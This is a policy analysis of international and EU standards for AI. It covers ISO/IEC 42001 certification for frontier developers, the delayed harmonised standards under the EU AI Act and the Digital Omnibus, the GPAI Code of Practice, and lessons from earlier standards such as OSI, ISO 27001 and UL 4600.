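Suppose a frontier developer with a 42001 certificate covering model development is preparing a new model. In a trial, it gives people without biological training tasks that stand in for steps in making a dangerous pathogen. Ten per cent complete them using ordinary Internet searches, and 40% with the model's help. What does the developer now have to do?

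| Stage | What 42001 requires | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Consider foreseeable misuse; document how it will test the model | Which biological tests to run, and how thoroughly |
| Assessing the result | Assess the risk and impact by its documented process | How much extra help is too much |
| Responding | Make a plan; have designated managers approve it and accept the remaining risk | Whether to retrain the model, filter its answers, restrict access or accept the risk |
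| Releasing | Check that the model meets the developer's own release requirements | What those requirements are |
| Informing others | Plan how to tell users about incidents; identify its duties to report | Whether to tell anyone when no law or contract requires it |

The duty to consider foreseeable misuse is probably the most useful requirement here. The standard does not mention biological weapons, but leading developers have tested for this danger for years, so a developer that never considered it would struggle to convince an auditor that the misuse was unforeseeable.

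After that, the standard largely lets developers set their own limits. Suppose developer A stops a release if the model more than doubles the novices' success rate, while developer B stops only if the rate rises more than fivefold. The rate here has risen fourfold, so A has to stop and B can release the model. Both can keep their certificates if they follow their procedures and keep good records. A could also raise its limit to match B's if the right managers approve the change and it remains consistent with the company's policy and legal duties.

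A's certificate still has some value. If A's managers ignore their own limit and release the model, they break a documented rule, and an auditor who examines that release should find the breach. A developer could make certification more useful by including its frontier safety framework in the certified management system. An outside auditor would then have a reason to check whether the company keeps the promises in the framework, although not whether those promises are strict enough.

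Timing is a further weakness, because the next surveillance audit may be months away and ISO/IEC 42001 does not require the developer to call in the certifier before release. An internal auditor could act sooner, but works for the company. Someone outside the company could stop the release only if a law, a contract or some other arrangement gave them that power.

### Do the documents fit language models and agents?

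SC 42 set most of its structure and programme between 2018 and 2021, before generative AI became widely used (Hallensleben, 2025, *Generative AI and international standardization*). Hallensleben, who chaired the European committee JTC 21, wrote in late 2024 that ISO and IEC had no draft standards on generative AI yet, and that the existing programme was taking up all the experts' attention.

The steps in ISO/IEC 42001 apply about as well to a company that trains language models as to one that sorts job applications, because they concern the company rather than its AI systems. Technical standards have aged less well. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted that many existing standards apply to language models, since those standards were written for systems with a single task. SC 42's standard for measuring performance, ISO/IEC 4213, began with classification. Its second edition adds regression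 (predicting a number), clustering and recommendation, according to the list in Nannini and colleagues, but the tasks in its title do not include writing text. SC 42 is addressing the evaluation of language systems in a separate project, ISO/IEC 23282.

Vocabulary is also catching up slowly, although definitions ought to be among the easier things to agree on. DIN's *Information technology* (2025), a notice from Germany's standards body, describes the first amendment to 22989, which adds terms for generative AI. In April 2024, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) extended the project's timetable to 36 months, with publication due on 26 October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release. The draft had completed its enquiry period by November 2025, but ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), a catalogue entry for the European edition, gives 17 March 2027 as the publication date.

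DIN lists a second amendment that began in October 2025. Potter, a blogger who follows the committee, describes revisions to 22989 and to ISO/IEC 23053, a framework for machine learning systems, along with a discussion of what "agentic AI" means.

Other work has picked up since Hallensleben wrote. In the year to September 2025, SC 42 added 17 projects, and its new areas of work include risks in generative AI, the quality of its output, descriptions of models, and the reporting of AI incidents. One working group plans to look at data management for agents within a year, and another plans to look for projects on agents within three years. A group on computational methods put "potential AGI related topic" at five years or more, which is a long time in a field where leading developers release several models a year. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range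 of human mental abilities.)

Agents pose a problem that better definitions will not solve. Nannini and colleagues stress that one company may supply the model while another builds the agent and connects it to payment systems or databases. Each could hold a 42001 certificate for its own work. The standard has controls for dividing responsibilities among suppliers and customers, but the two companies would have to agree on who tests the combined system, and neither certificate would prove that anyone had tested it. An agent's behaviour can also change when its owner connects a new tool, even if the model stays the same. Under 42001, the owner would have to judge whether the change was significant enough to repeat the risk assessment.

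### Who uses the standards?

There is little evidence of how widely ISO/IEC 42001 has been adopted. It comes mainly from Roberts and Ziosi's interviews, which give no adoption rate, and from certificate announcements by companies such as Anthropic and the large IT services company Infosys.

Governments have promoted 42001 more than the other documents. Singapore has adopted it as a national standard, which IMDA, the country's digital regulator, lists as SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024. Singapore's enterprise agency also runs an accreditation programme for the standard, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing*. Both steps make certificates easier to obtain and trust, but they aren't evidence of how many companies have one.

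The easiest way to measure a standard's use is to count certificates, but Roberts and Ziosi found no public figures for AI standards like those Cihon cited for ISO 14001. Even a full count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates would leave out companies that follow the standard without paying for an audit.

The use of guidance is harder to track. A company might base its whole risk process on 23894 and never mention it, or buy a copy that nobody reads. ISO sells the Technical Specification on AI testing for 159 Swiss francs, but sales figures would not show whether anyone had changed a test because of it. Customer demand for certificates is even harder to observe, because it usually appears in private contracts or supplier questionnaires.

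Companies also choose what to announce, and they have more reason to publicise a new certificate than a failed audit or a lapsed certificate. Their announcements are therefore good evidence that some frontier developers find 42001 worth having, but a poor guide to how common certification is. They also do not show whether certified companies build safer models. To find out, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without certificates, or the same companies before and after certification, using an independent measure of safety.

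### Where the documents fall

The main documents can be placed on the two distinctions between higher-level and detailed rules, and between established and unsettled issues.

| Document | Level | Issue |
|---|---|---|
| 22989, terminology | Definitions used at both levels | Established for older AI; still changing for generative AI and agents |
| 23894, risk management | Higher-level guidance | Established process; limits left to the user |
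| 42001, management system | Higher-level requirements | Established process; can be applied to unsettled risks |
| 42005, impact assessment | Higher-level guidance | Established steps; effects of general-purpose models are hard to predict |
| 5259-2, data quality measures | Detailed | Established for structured data; less so for web-scale text |
| 42119-2, testing | Between the two: techniques, without pass marks | Established for software; partly unsettled for AI |
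| TS 6254, explainability | Detailed description of methods | Unsettled |

SC 42 writes detailed documents, though a strict reading of Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour would suggest otherwise. Its most convincing detailed work is on data quality, where it could build on older standards and different teams can repeat the measurements. Its explainability document took almost five years and describes a range of methods and their uses without requiring any one of them.

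Higher-level documents can cover unsettled issues more easily because their drafters can leave the disputed part unspecified. This allowed SC 42 to finish 42001 while the technology was changing, and it is also why developers A and B can both be certified.

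## How has the EU's reliance on AI standards worked out?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the largest test so far of whether a law on AI can rely on standards. It sets broad duties for companies and leaves the technical detail to standards, which the Commission wanted by April 2025. By October 2026, companies could use only one of those standards to claim compliance, and the EU had postponed the duties that the others were meant to detail.

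### From a legal duty to a standard

The standards cover *high-risk* AI systems, most of which the Act identifies by their use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that sorts CVs, scores exams or helps decide who gets a loan. The company that puts such a system on the market, its *provider*, must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, keep logs and let people oversee it. The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but the Act does not specify how accurate a CV-sorting tool must be or how to measure its accuracy.

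A standard that fills such a gap goes through five steps, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes in part:

1. *Request.* The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards and specifies which legal requirements they should cover. For the AI Act it named ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. *Drafting.* Experts in JTC 21 write the text. Commission officials attend the meetings as observers but do not draft.
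3. *Enquiry and vote.* National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft, and normally vote again on the final text.
4. *Review.* The Commission checks whether the published standard matches the law. It hires consultants to assess some standards, but for the AI Act it chose to do the work itself, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, a guide from a non-profit concerned with AI risk.
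5. *Citation.* If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clause answers which legal requirement.

Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which in the Commission's account shifts the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator suspects that a CV-sorting tool keeps inadequate logs. If the provider followed a cited standard on logging, the regulator has to show that the logs still fall short of the Act. Otherwise, the provider has to show that they are adequate. Providers can comply without using the standards, but a small firm without specialist lawyers has a strong reason to use them. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard on logging doesn't help a provider show that it meets the Act's accuracy requirements.

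### Two missed deadlines and a change in the law

The Commission sent CEN and CENELEC its request for standards in May 2023, and they missed the April 2025 deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service still updates, records that the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and moved the deadline to August, which the two bodies also missed.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures, described in *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the end of 2026. If a draft passed the enquiry vote, it would be published without a final vote. National bodies would still vote once on each text, but JTC 21 would not address their comments until the next edition.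 CEN and CENELEC called the measures exceptional and temporary.

In November 2025, the Commission meanwhile proposed changing the law so that the start of the high-risk duties would depend on whether standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's law-firm briefing *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. With fixed dates, slow standards work can't delay the law indefinitely, but the dates may arrive before the standards are ready, which is the problem the EU had just had.

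The result was the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Parliament's timeline lists its adoption on 29 May 2026, but according to the regulation's text, Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

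| High-risk systems | Original start | New start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Late standards were one of several reasons the legislators gave. They also said that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the Act, and that guidance and *common specifications* had arrived late. Common specifications are technical requirements that the Commission can adopt itself when standards are missing. The standards bodies therefore do not deserve all the blame.

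Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only gained time. Raposo's main complaint is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a delay doesn't fix. But the extra time helps with standards whose drafts are nearly ready, though much less with those that nobody knows how to write.

### One standard in force

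The first standard approved was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, and announced its publication on 30 July. The Commission cited it in October, the month that the Parliament's timeline instead gives for publication. The standard took legal effect on 14 October 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records, 41 months after the Commission's original request.

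CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) links the standard mainly to Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers to have a quality management system. Nannini and colleagues describe how the standard works, based on the draft that went to public enquiry. A provider lists every legal requirement that applies to each of its systems, then chooses a way to meet each one, for example by following another harmonised standard. After the sale, it monitors the system and reports serious incidents.

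This makes EN 18286 the framework for the whole set of standards, but the rest of the set is missing. A provider of CV-sorting software can now organise its compliance work in a way the law presumes to be adequate, but it still has to work out for itself what would satisfy the Act on accuracy or human oversight. No one has tested the presumption in a dispute, because the duties do not start until December 2027.

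By July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was preparing 35 more, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. The published documents include technical reports and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, so the total is a poor measure of progress on the Commission's request. The status of the ten subjects is as follows.

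| Subject in the request | JTC 21 document | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry in autumn 2026 |
| Logging, transparency, human oversight | prEN 18229, parts 1 to 3 | In development |
| Accuracy, robustness | Part of prEN 18229 in January 2026; JTC 21 has since rearranged the parts | In development |
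| Data quality | prEN 18284, with prEN 18283 on bias | In development |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | In development |

In Germany, the enquiry on the risk management draft ran from 11 September to 11 November 2026 (DIN, 2026). If the national bodies approve the draft and skip the final vote, CEN and CENELEC could publish it around the turn of the year. EN 18286 was cited about three months after its adoption. At that pace, the risk management standard would have legal effect by spring 2027, leaving providers perhaps eight months to apply it before their duties begin. They will have less time to apply any standard whose draft has not yet reached its enquiry.

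A new paragraph in the AI Act, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the Commission to request more standards, this time to help companies comply with the AI Act and older product laws at the same time. The legislators want drafters to base these on harmonised standards that the Commission has already cited, and it has cited one for the AI Act.

### Why did it take so long?

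Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed, but the dates suggest that a good part of the delay came before the drafting. The Commission made its request while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, and the final text did not appear until July 2024. JTC 21 had adopted the quality management project by September 2024, about 16 months after the request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024). The members approved the finished text roughly two years after the project was adopted, which is considerably faster than SC 42 managed with ISO/IEC 42001.

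The subject was also new to product standards. A standard for lifts deals with injuries, but the AI Act covers fundamental rights as well as health and safety, so its risk standard has to deal with discrimination and loss of privacy. Nannini and colleagues report that the Commission's Joint Research Centre found no precedent for this in this branch of EU law. Engineers can agree more easily on how much weight a cable must hold than on how much risk of discrimination is acceptable in recruitment.

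JTC 21 also had to find consensus among the more than 1,000 experts who contribute to its work. The risk management draft alone attracted over 400 requests to reconsider parts of it. The drafts depend on one another. For instance, the data quality draft relies on the bias draft for some of its requirements, so a provider cannot fully apply it until JTC 21 finishes the bias draft.

### Why not adopt the ISO documents?

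The EU prefers to use international standards where it can, and SC 42 already had documents on risk, data and management. Agreements with ISO and IEC allow the European bodies to adopt an international text in full, and they are doing this for some of the supporting documents, such as those on logging and on evaluating language systems. But in 2024 JTC 21 turned down joint development with ISO and IEC on risk management and trustworthiness because of what the ETUC newsletter called "the specificities of the European context".

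The main obstacle was that ISO and the AI Act define risk differently. ISO's general guide to risk management, on which SC 42 based its own, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives. The AI Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The scope of the European draft, given in DIN's *AI Risk Management*, excludes managing risks that organisations face.

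The two definitions can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a company discovers that its CV-sorting tool wrongly rejects 300 qualified applicants a year. Few of them will find out, so the company sees a 2% chance of losing a €500,000 lawsuit, an expected cost of €10,000. Fixing the tool would cost €60,000. If the company's objective is profit, it should leave the tool alone. Under the Act, the harm to the applicants counts whether or not it costs the company anything.

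Nannini and colleagues conclude that ISO/IEC 42001 manages risk to the organisation while EN 18286 manages risk to people outside it, and that an extra annex could not bridge the difference. This distinction is slightly too sharp, because ISO/IEC 42001 also requires an organisation to assess what its systems could do to individuals and society. A conscientious company would notice the 300 applicants under either standard. Unlike EN 18286, however, ISO/IEC 42001 lets the company decide how much they matter. The Commission makes the narrower claim that the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match those of the quality management system in the Act, which is enough to explain why it asked for a new standard.

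The European draft from JTC 21 changes whose losses a company has to count, but it leaves the company to solve the harder problem of deciding how large those losses may be. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but its scope excludes specifying acceptable levels. Two companies that sell CV-sorting tools could therefore choose different limits and both follow the standard, just as two developers with different limits on biological risk can both hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

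### Robustness: a requirement without a test

A standard can also be too vague to help, as *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) shows for robustness. The Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. When the paper was written, Europe had adopted only one international document on robustness, which defines it as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. No real system can do that, so a tester has to decide which circumstances count.

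They compare two studies of AI that detects disease in medical images. The first tested whether a system that looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples could withstand sabotage. The researchers altered the images with six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. The second tested whether a system that looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays would work on unfamiliar patients. Its researchers trained the system on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones.

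Both teams measured AUROC before and after the change. AUROC is the chance that the system rates a randomly chosen sick patient as more likely to be sick than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A system that scored 0.95 on ordinary images, 0.93 on images from a foreign hospital and 0.55 under attack would pass the second team's kind of test and fail the first's. A standard that requires only robustness gives the provider no reason to run the test its system would fail, and sets no limit on how far the score may drop.

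The Commission's request went further than this, calling for concrete, verifiable specifications and at least a range of technical options for providers to choose from. But the Joint Research Centre also wanted a few standards that apply across all sectors yet are "sufficiently prescriptive and clear". Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one text can do both. They would keep a general standard for shared terms and principles, add standards for particular fields such as medical imaging, and have the European bodies maintain a repository of current tests that providers could help update.

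Some of their criticism is a forecast, because the drafts were confidential and they had to judge the planned standards from published outlines. The document they quote is a Technical Report, which cannot set requirements anyway. Still, the example helps to distinguish a lack of testing knowledge from a text that is too broad to be specific. Specialists in medical imaging do know how to test for attacks and for unfamiliar patients. The general text is vague because it has to cover imaging, recruitment and credit scoring, so a detailed specification for one field might be feasible.

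### General-purpose models got a code instead

Most of this record concerns uses far from the frontier, such as scoring loan applicants, which companies were doing with statistical models long before chatbots. If consensus bodies could not write standards for such uses within two years, that is discouraging for anyone who wants them to keep up with frontier models. But we can't judge from this record how they would handle frontier safety, because as of October 2026 the Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

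The two subjects overlap. A recruitment agent built on a frontier language model is high-risk because of what it does, so its provider needs the high-risk standards, while the model's developer has separate duties. Nannini and colleagues found that JTC 21's drafts take some account of agents. Under the risk management draft, for example, a provider has to consider a system's autonomy. But important research on how attackers can misuse an agent's tools came out too late for drafting the cybersecurity standard, and the January 2026 working documents did not yet reflect it.

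For the models themselves, the Commission relies on a Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting for the Commission's AI Office. They began in autumn 2024, published three drafts and took comments from more than 1,000 participants, including AI developers, academics and civil society groups. National standards bodies had no vote, and the experts decided which comments to accept. The Code missed its legal deadline by about ten weeks but took less than a year.

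It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter is only for developers of models with *systemic risk*, a category that covers models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and any others that the Commission designates. A developer that signs it agrees to:

- write a safety framework and keep it up to date;
- assess at least four dangers, namely help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation;
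- define levels of risk in advance and decide by them whether to go ahead with a model;
- protect the model against misuse and theft;
- send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards;
- report serious incidents.

The chapter also calls for outside evaluators, with some exceptions. By August 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

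This is a higher-level rule on an unsettled issue, a category that Roberts and Ziosi's division of labour doesn't clearly assign to anyone. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the Code leaves developers to set their own limits. It is stricter than that standard in other ways, since it specifies the dangers developers must test for and requires them to report to a regulator.

Signatories may cite the Code as evidence that they meet their duties, and the AI Office takes it into account, but they do not get the presumption of conformity. The legislators confirmed this in 2026, when they removed the Commission's power to approve codes formally through an implementing act. They reasoned that such approval was not strictly necessary because codes have "limited legal effect".

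The Code's weaker status probably helped it appear quickly. Its drafters did not have to write clauses precise enough to shift a burden of proof, or win over two-thirds of a committee. The Code took under a year and EN 18286 took 41 months, but given these lighter requirements, the gap is not evidence that the same experts could have produced a harmonised standard in a year. Still, the Code shows that a regulator can get a usable text on frontier risks, and signatures from most of the leading Western developers, without a standards body.

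### The Commission's plan to speed things up

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed a new law on European standardisation that aims to cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The original AI request gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, about a third of the current average, to write standards on an unfamiliar subject for a law that wasn't finished. The new target would do little for AI. EN 18286 was 17 months late even though it went from request to citation in less than three and a half years, which is already within the four-year target.

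Other parts of the proposal could matter more. The Commission would set clearer deadlines in its requests and clarify when it may fall back on common specifications. Common specifications can also carry a presumption of conformity, so the Commission could use them to fill a gap, such as the missing rules on accuracy, without waiting for JTC 21. But it would need the technical expertise to write them, and the Omnibus recitals list common specifications among the things that were late.

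The Commission would also let companies use interim results to support a claim of conformity. It would accept technical specifications from outside the official European bodies under defined conditions, and allow other standards organisations to contribute. A consortium's test for language models might then gain a role in EU law without years of work in JTC 21. This would be close to the partnership Roberts and Ziosi recommend, and would raise the same worry about how much power the consortium gains.

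Reactions to the proposal have been mixed. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open technology. The Commission says the proposal will give smaller companies more of a say, as EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports. SMEUnited, which represents those companies, fears it would reduce their part in standardisation to supporting EU legislation, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

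Parliament and the Council must still agree to the proposal. They took about eight months over the Omnibus, which they treated as urgent, and this proposal covers every industry from batteries to construction. Even if they move as quickly again, it would pass in mid-2027, only about six months before the first high-risk duties begin. JTC 21 will probably have to finish the current AI standards under the old rules. The reform is more likely to affect the standards the Commission requests next, which could include the first for general-purpose models.

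## Can a standard be written before a technology settles?

Committees in other fields have sometimes written standards before a technology matured, with mixed results, so the EU's delays alone may not show that committees should wait. ISO tried to standardise computer networks early, but the Internet's protocols were adopted instead. It did much better with information security, although attackers constantly change their methods. An American body wrote a standard for driverless vehicles when very few were on the road. ISO also wrote one on social responsibility, where people disagreed about values more than about technology.

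### How ISO lost to the Internet

In the 1970s, computers from different manufacturers could rarely exchange data. In 1977 British industry representatives proposed that ISO set up a committee to design a common system, which became Open Systems Interconnection (OSI). *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes how the committee divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, so that separate groups could write the rules for each. ISO published the overall model in 1984, and rules for particular layers followed.

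OSI had strong official support. Almost every government opposed the Internet's protocols as a non-standard American technology, according to the Internet Hall of Fame's *Untold Internet* (2015). Even the United States, which had paid for the Internet, announced in 1988 that its agencies would have to buy OSI-compliant computers from August 1990.

By then the rival system, TCP/IP, had been running for years. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published the design behind these core Internet protocols in 1974. Cerf and a French colleague also proposed a related design to the international telecoms committee, which rejected it in 1975 as too risky and untested. Cerf then joined Kahn at ARPA, the US defence research agency, where a small group of contractors could build the protocols without needing dozens of delegations to agree. ARPA made its contractors switch to TCP/IP on 1 January 1983, so the Internet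 Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open body of engineers founded in 1986, inherited a working system.

ISO's procedures slowed OSI down because anyone with an interest could take part and delegates argued over the smallest points of wording. The delegates also avoided settling the largest technical dispute. Telephone engineers wanted a network to set up a path before sending data, as in a phone call, while computer scientists wanted to send each packet separately. OSI included both options, which made it larger and more complex. The IETF emphasized working software more than ISO did. Under its rules in the 1990s, a specification could advance beyond the first stage only if at least two independent implementations worked together. Internet software was also free, whereas companies had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper.

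In the mailing-list reply *OSI*, early Internet engineer Chiappa (2013) calls Russell's history accurate but thinks it concentrates too much on process. TCP/IP had a head start in users, and people join a network to reach other people. If 1,000 universities were on the Internet and ten on an OSI network, the next university would choose the Internet even if OSI had the better design.

The IETF's later history supports Chiappa. In 1996, the IETF defined IPv6, a successor to the Internet's main addressing protocol. Seventeen years later, IPv6 carried about 1% of Internet traffic. The IETF was quick and respected, but the old protocol still worked, and most users gained little by switching before everyone else.

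Roberts and Ziosi doubt that the IETF's success would carry over to safety rules, because firms have even less reason of their own to adopt them. Competition between standards let buyers reject OSI for a protocol that served them better, but firms that can choose among safety rules may well pick the least demanding. The IETF's insistence on trying out a specification before making it a standard does carry over.

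### Information security: a stable process for changing threats

ISO/IEC 27001 began as a British code of practice in the early 1990s. In 2005, ISO and IEC adopted the part that organisations can be certified against, and they revised it in 2013 and 2022 (Özmen, Heikkilä and Ojanen, *Exploring the Adoption of the International Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC*). So British firms had more than a decade of experience with the approach before it became an international standard.

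The standard works like ISO/IEC 42001 but covers security risks. It has its own annex of controls, such as access limits and staff training. When a new kind of attack appears, the organisation can respond through its next risk assessment without waiting for ISO to revise the standard.

The list of controls in ISO 27001's annex goes out of date faster than the standard's process for identifying risks. According to Bright Defense's *ISO 27001* (2026), the 2022 edition added 11 controls, including one for cloud services, which businesses had been using for years. An organisation that relied on the old list could have missed the risk from cloud services, although following the process properly should have revealed it.

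*Adoption of the Information Security Management System Standard ISO/IEC 27001* (Mirtsch, 2023) reports that there were 31,910 valid certificates worldwide at the end of 2018, fewer than scholars had expected. ISO's survey counted 47,291 for 2023 and 96,709 for 2024. Much of that increase may be due to a new counting method, which Bright Defense says captured more of the existing certificates. Law has helped the standard spread. For instance, German authorities require energy providers to submit certificates. Elsewhere, uptake is patchy even where we would expect it to be high. Özmen and colleagues found that 35 of 97 very large Finnish technology firms were certified.

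It is much harder to tell whether certified firms are more secure. Mirtsch surveyed German organisations and found that those with certificates had fewer breaches. But careful firms may be more likely to seek a certificate, which would make certification look more effective than it is. Firms also often improve their security after an attack, which biases the comparison in the other direction. The UK government's *Cyber security longitudinal survey* (2026), which follows the same organisations over several years, found that those harmed by an incident were more likely to tighten their basic controls afterwards.

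Gandal, Moore and colleagues show in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents* that a simple comparison of firms can mislead. They used a compulsory survey of Israeli firms and analysed the 993 that knew of government security guidance issued in 2017. In the raw data, firms with more precautions had more incidents. The researchers then compared firms that had fully implemented the guidance with those that had not, because the former had probably taken precautions before the incidents. The relationship reversed. Among the riskiest firms, taking six basic precautions, such as two-factor authentication and prompt software updates, cut the chance of an incident within a year from 80% to 42%.

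That estimate assumes that following the guidance made a difference only through the precautions counted, but firms that follow guidance may also be more careful in other ways. The estimate also concerns precautions, not certificates. The closest to a direct test of ISO/IEC 27001 is Øyvind Toftegaard's study of Norwegian electricity grid operators, summarised on the NTNU profile page *Øyvind Anders Arntzen Toftegaard*. The study predicted that certification would improve technical security at small operators and reduce it at large ones, with no clear result for those in between.

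A negative effect from certification is surprising but plausible. *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) describes a certificate as a badge that a firm can display, whereas other security spending, though possibly more effective, sends no such signal. A large operator with a good security team could lose by moving that team's time from technical work to paperwork. A small operator that had never listed its risks would have more to gain.

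ISO/IEC 27001 has stayed in use for two decades while the threats changed, but the evidence that it reduces breaches is weak. There is little reason to expect a better record from ISO/IEC 42001.

### Automated driving: standardising the argument

ISO's older standard for vehicle electronics, ISO 26262, deals with faults such as a broken brake sensor. A driverless car can also crash with every part working, for example if its software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. ISO 21448 covers this second problem, which engineers call the *safety of the intended functionality*. Engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, then redesign the vehicle to handle the known hazards and test it widely to find unknown ones.

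ISO published ISO 21448 as a Publicly Available Specification in January 2019 and as a full International Standard in June 2022, so companies had a provisional text more than three years before the final one. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) still describes ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 as insufficient for the higher levels of automation, and uses other standards to fill the gap.

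One of these is UL 4600, which Underwriters Laboratories published in April 2020. It is an American national standard, not an international one in the ISO sense, although its voting committee included members from Europe and Asia. Philip Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, described the approach as "standardizing the safety case" in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

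A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. UL 4600 is closer to a *goal-based* standard, which specifies what a developer has to show and lets the developer choose how. A *prescriptive* standard would instead specify a sensor, a braking distance or a test. UL 4600 does prescribe many topics that the safety case must address, but Underwriters Laboratories says it sets no pass/fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk.

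Suppose a company wants to run a driverless delivery van on city streets at up to 30 km/h. Its main claim is that the van is acceptably safe there. One branch of the argument might deal with pedestrians who step out from between parked cars:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The van can stop for a pedestrian 10 metres ahead | It travels about 4 metres before the brakes act and 6 metres while braking | Braking tests on a track |
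| It recognises pedestrians at that distance | Cameras and radar overlap, so one can catch what the other misses | Tests with adults, children and wheelchair users, by day and night |
| It copes with a dirty sensor | It notices the problem and pulls over | Tests with mud on each sensor |
| It limits the danger to people who appear closer than 10 metres | Beside parked cars it slows to 15 km/h, at which it can stop in about 3.5 metres | Speed records; simulations of sudden crossings |

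The van will still hit someone who steps out two metres ahead. The company has to state this remaining risk and argue that it is acceptable, perhaps by comparing the van with human drivers. If people later step out suddenly in front of the vans more often than the simulations assumed, the company has to revisit the fourth claim.

A prescriptive test might send a dummy across the road 12 metres ahead of a van. Any laboratory could repeat the test and compare different companies' vans. But a company could tune its van to the dummy and still fail when a child chases a ball into the road, and a committee would have to foresee every situation worth testing. A safety case requires the developer to look for those situations and lets it use new evidence without waiting for a new standard.

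The standard also changes quickly. In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, one of the standard's principal contributors expected an update every year or two, with a transition period in which companies could still use the older version. A 2023 update added guidance for driverless trucks. UL Standards & Engagement, the organisation now responsible for UL 4600, says that the delivery company Gatik bases its safety case on the standard, and that a proposed American law, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require safety cases for driverless trucks that cross state lines. This is good evidence that companies can use the standard, but not that it reduces crashes.

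### Social responsibility: agreement without force

Social responsibility covers how an organisation should treat its workers, its customers, the communities around it and the environment. ISO approved a project on the subject in January 2005 and published ISO 26000 in November 2010. The Swedish and Brazilian standards bodies jointly led about 450 experts from 99 countries, divided into six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations, and a mixed group that included researchers. The project took longer than ISO's new deadline would allow, even with the longest extension.

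The resulting guidance covers seven subjects, including human rights, labour practices and consumer issues. It sets out what organisations should consider but contains no requirements. The drafters could use texts governments had already negotiated, such as the conventions of the International Labour Organization, so they did not have to settle every dispute over values themselves. In the final ballot, 66 of the 71 participating members that voted were in favour, and five, including the United States and India, were against.

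ISO 26000 won that support by giving up almost every means by which a voluntary document gains force. Its scope clause rules out certification and calls any offer to certify against the standard a misrepresentation. The clause also says that the standard is not suitable for regulatory or contractual use and should not count as an "international standard" under WTO rules. Many companies and developing countries had feared that a certifiable standard would add costs and become a barrier to trade.

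Some users of ISO 26000 wanted more than guidance, and in 2011 Denmark's standards body published DS 49001, a certifiable management system standard based on it. The international text gave the Danes an agreed list of subjects, to which they could add requirements without persuading other countries to accept them. For AI, this suggests that a global committee could agree on what developers should consider when values conflict, and leave binding rules to countries or regions that agree more closely.

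### What the early standards had in common

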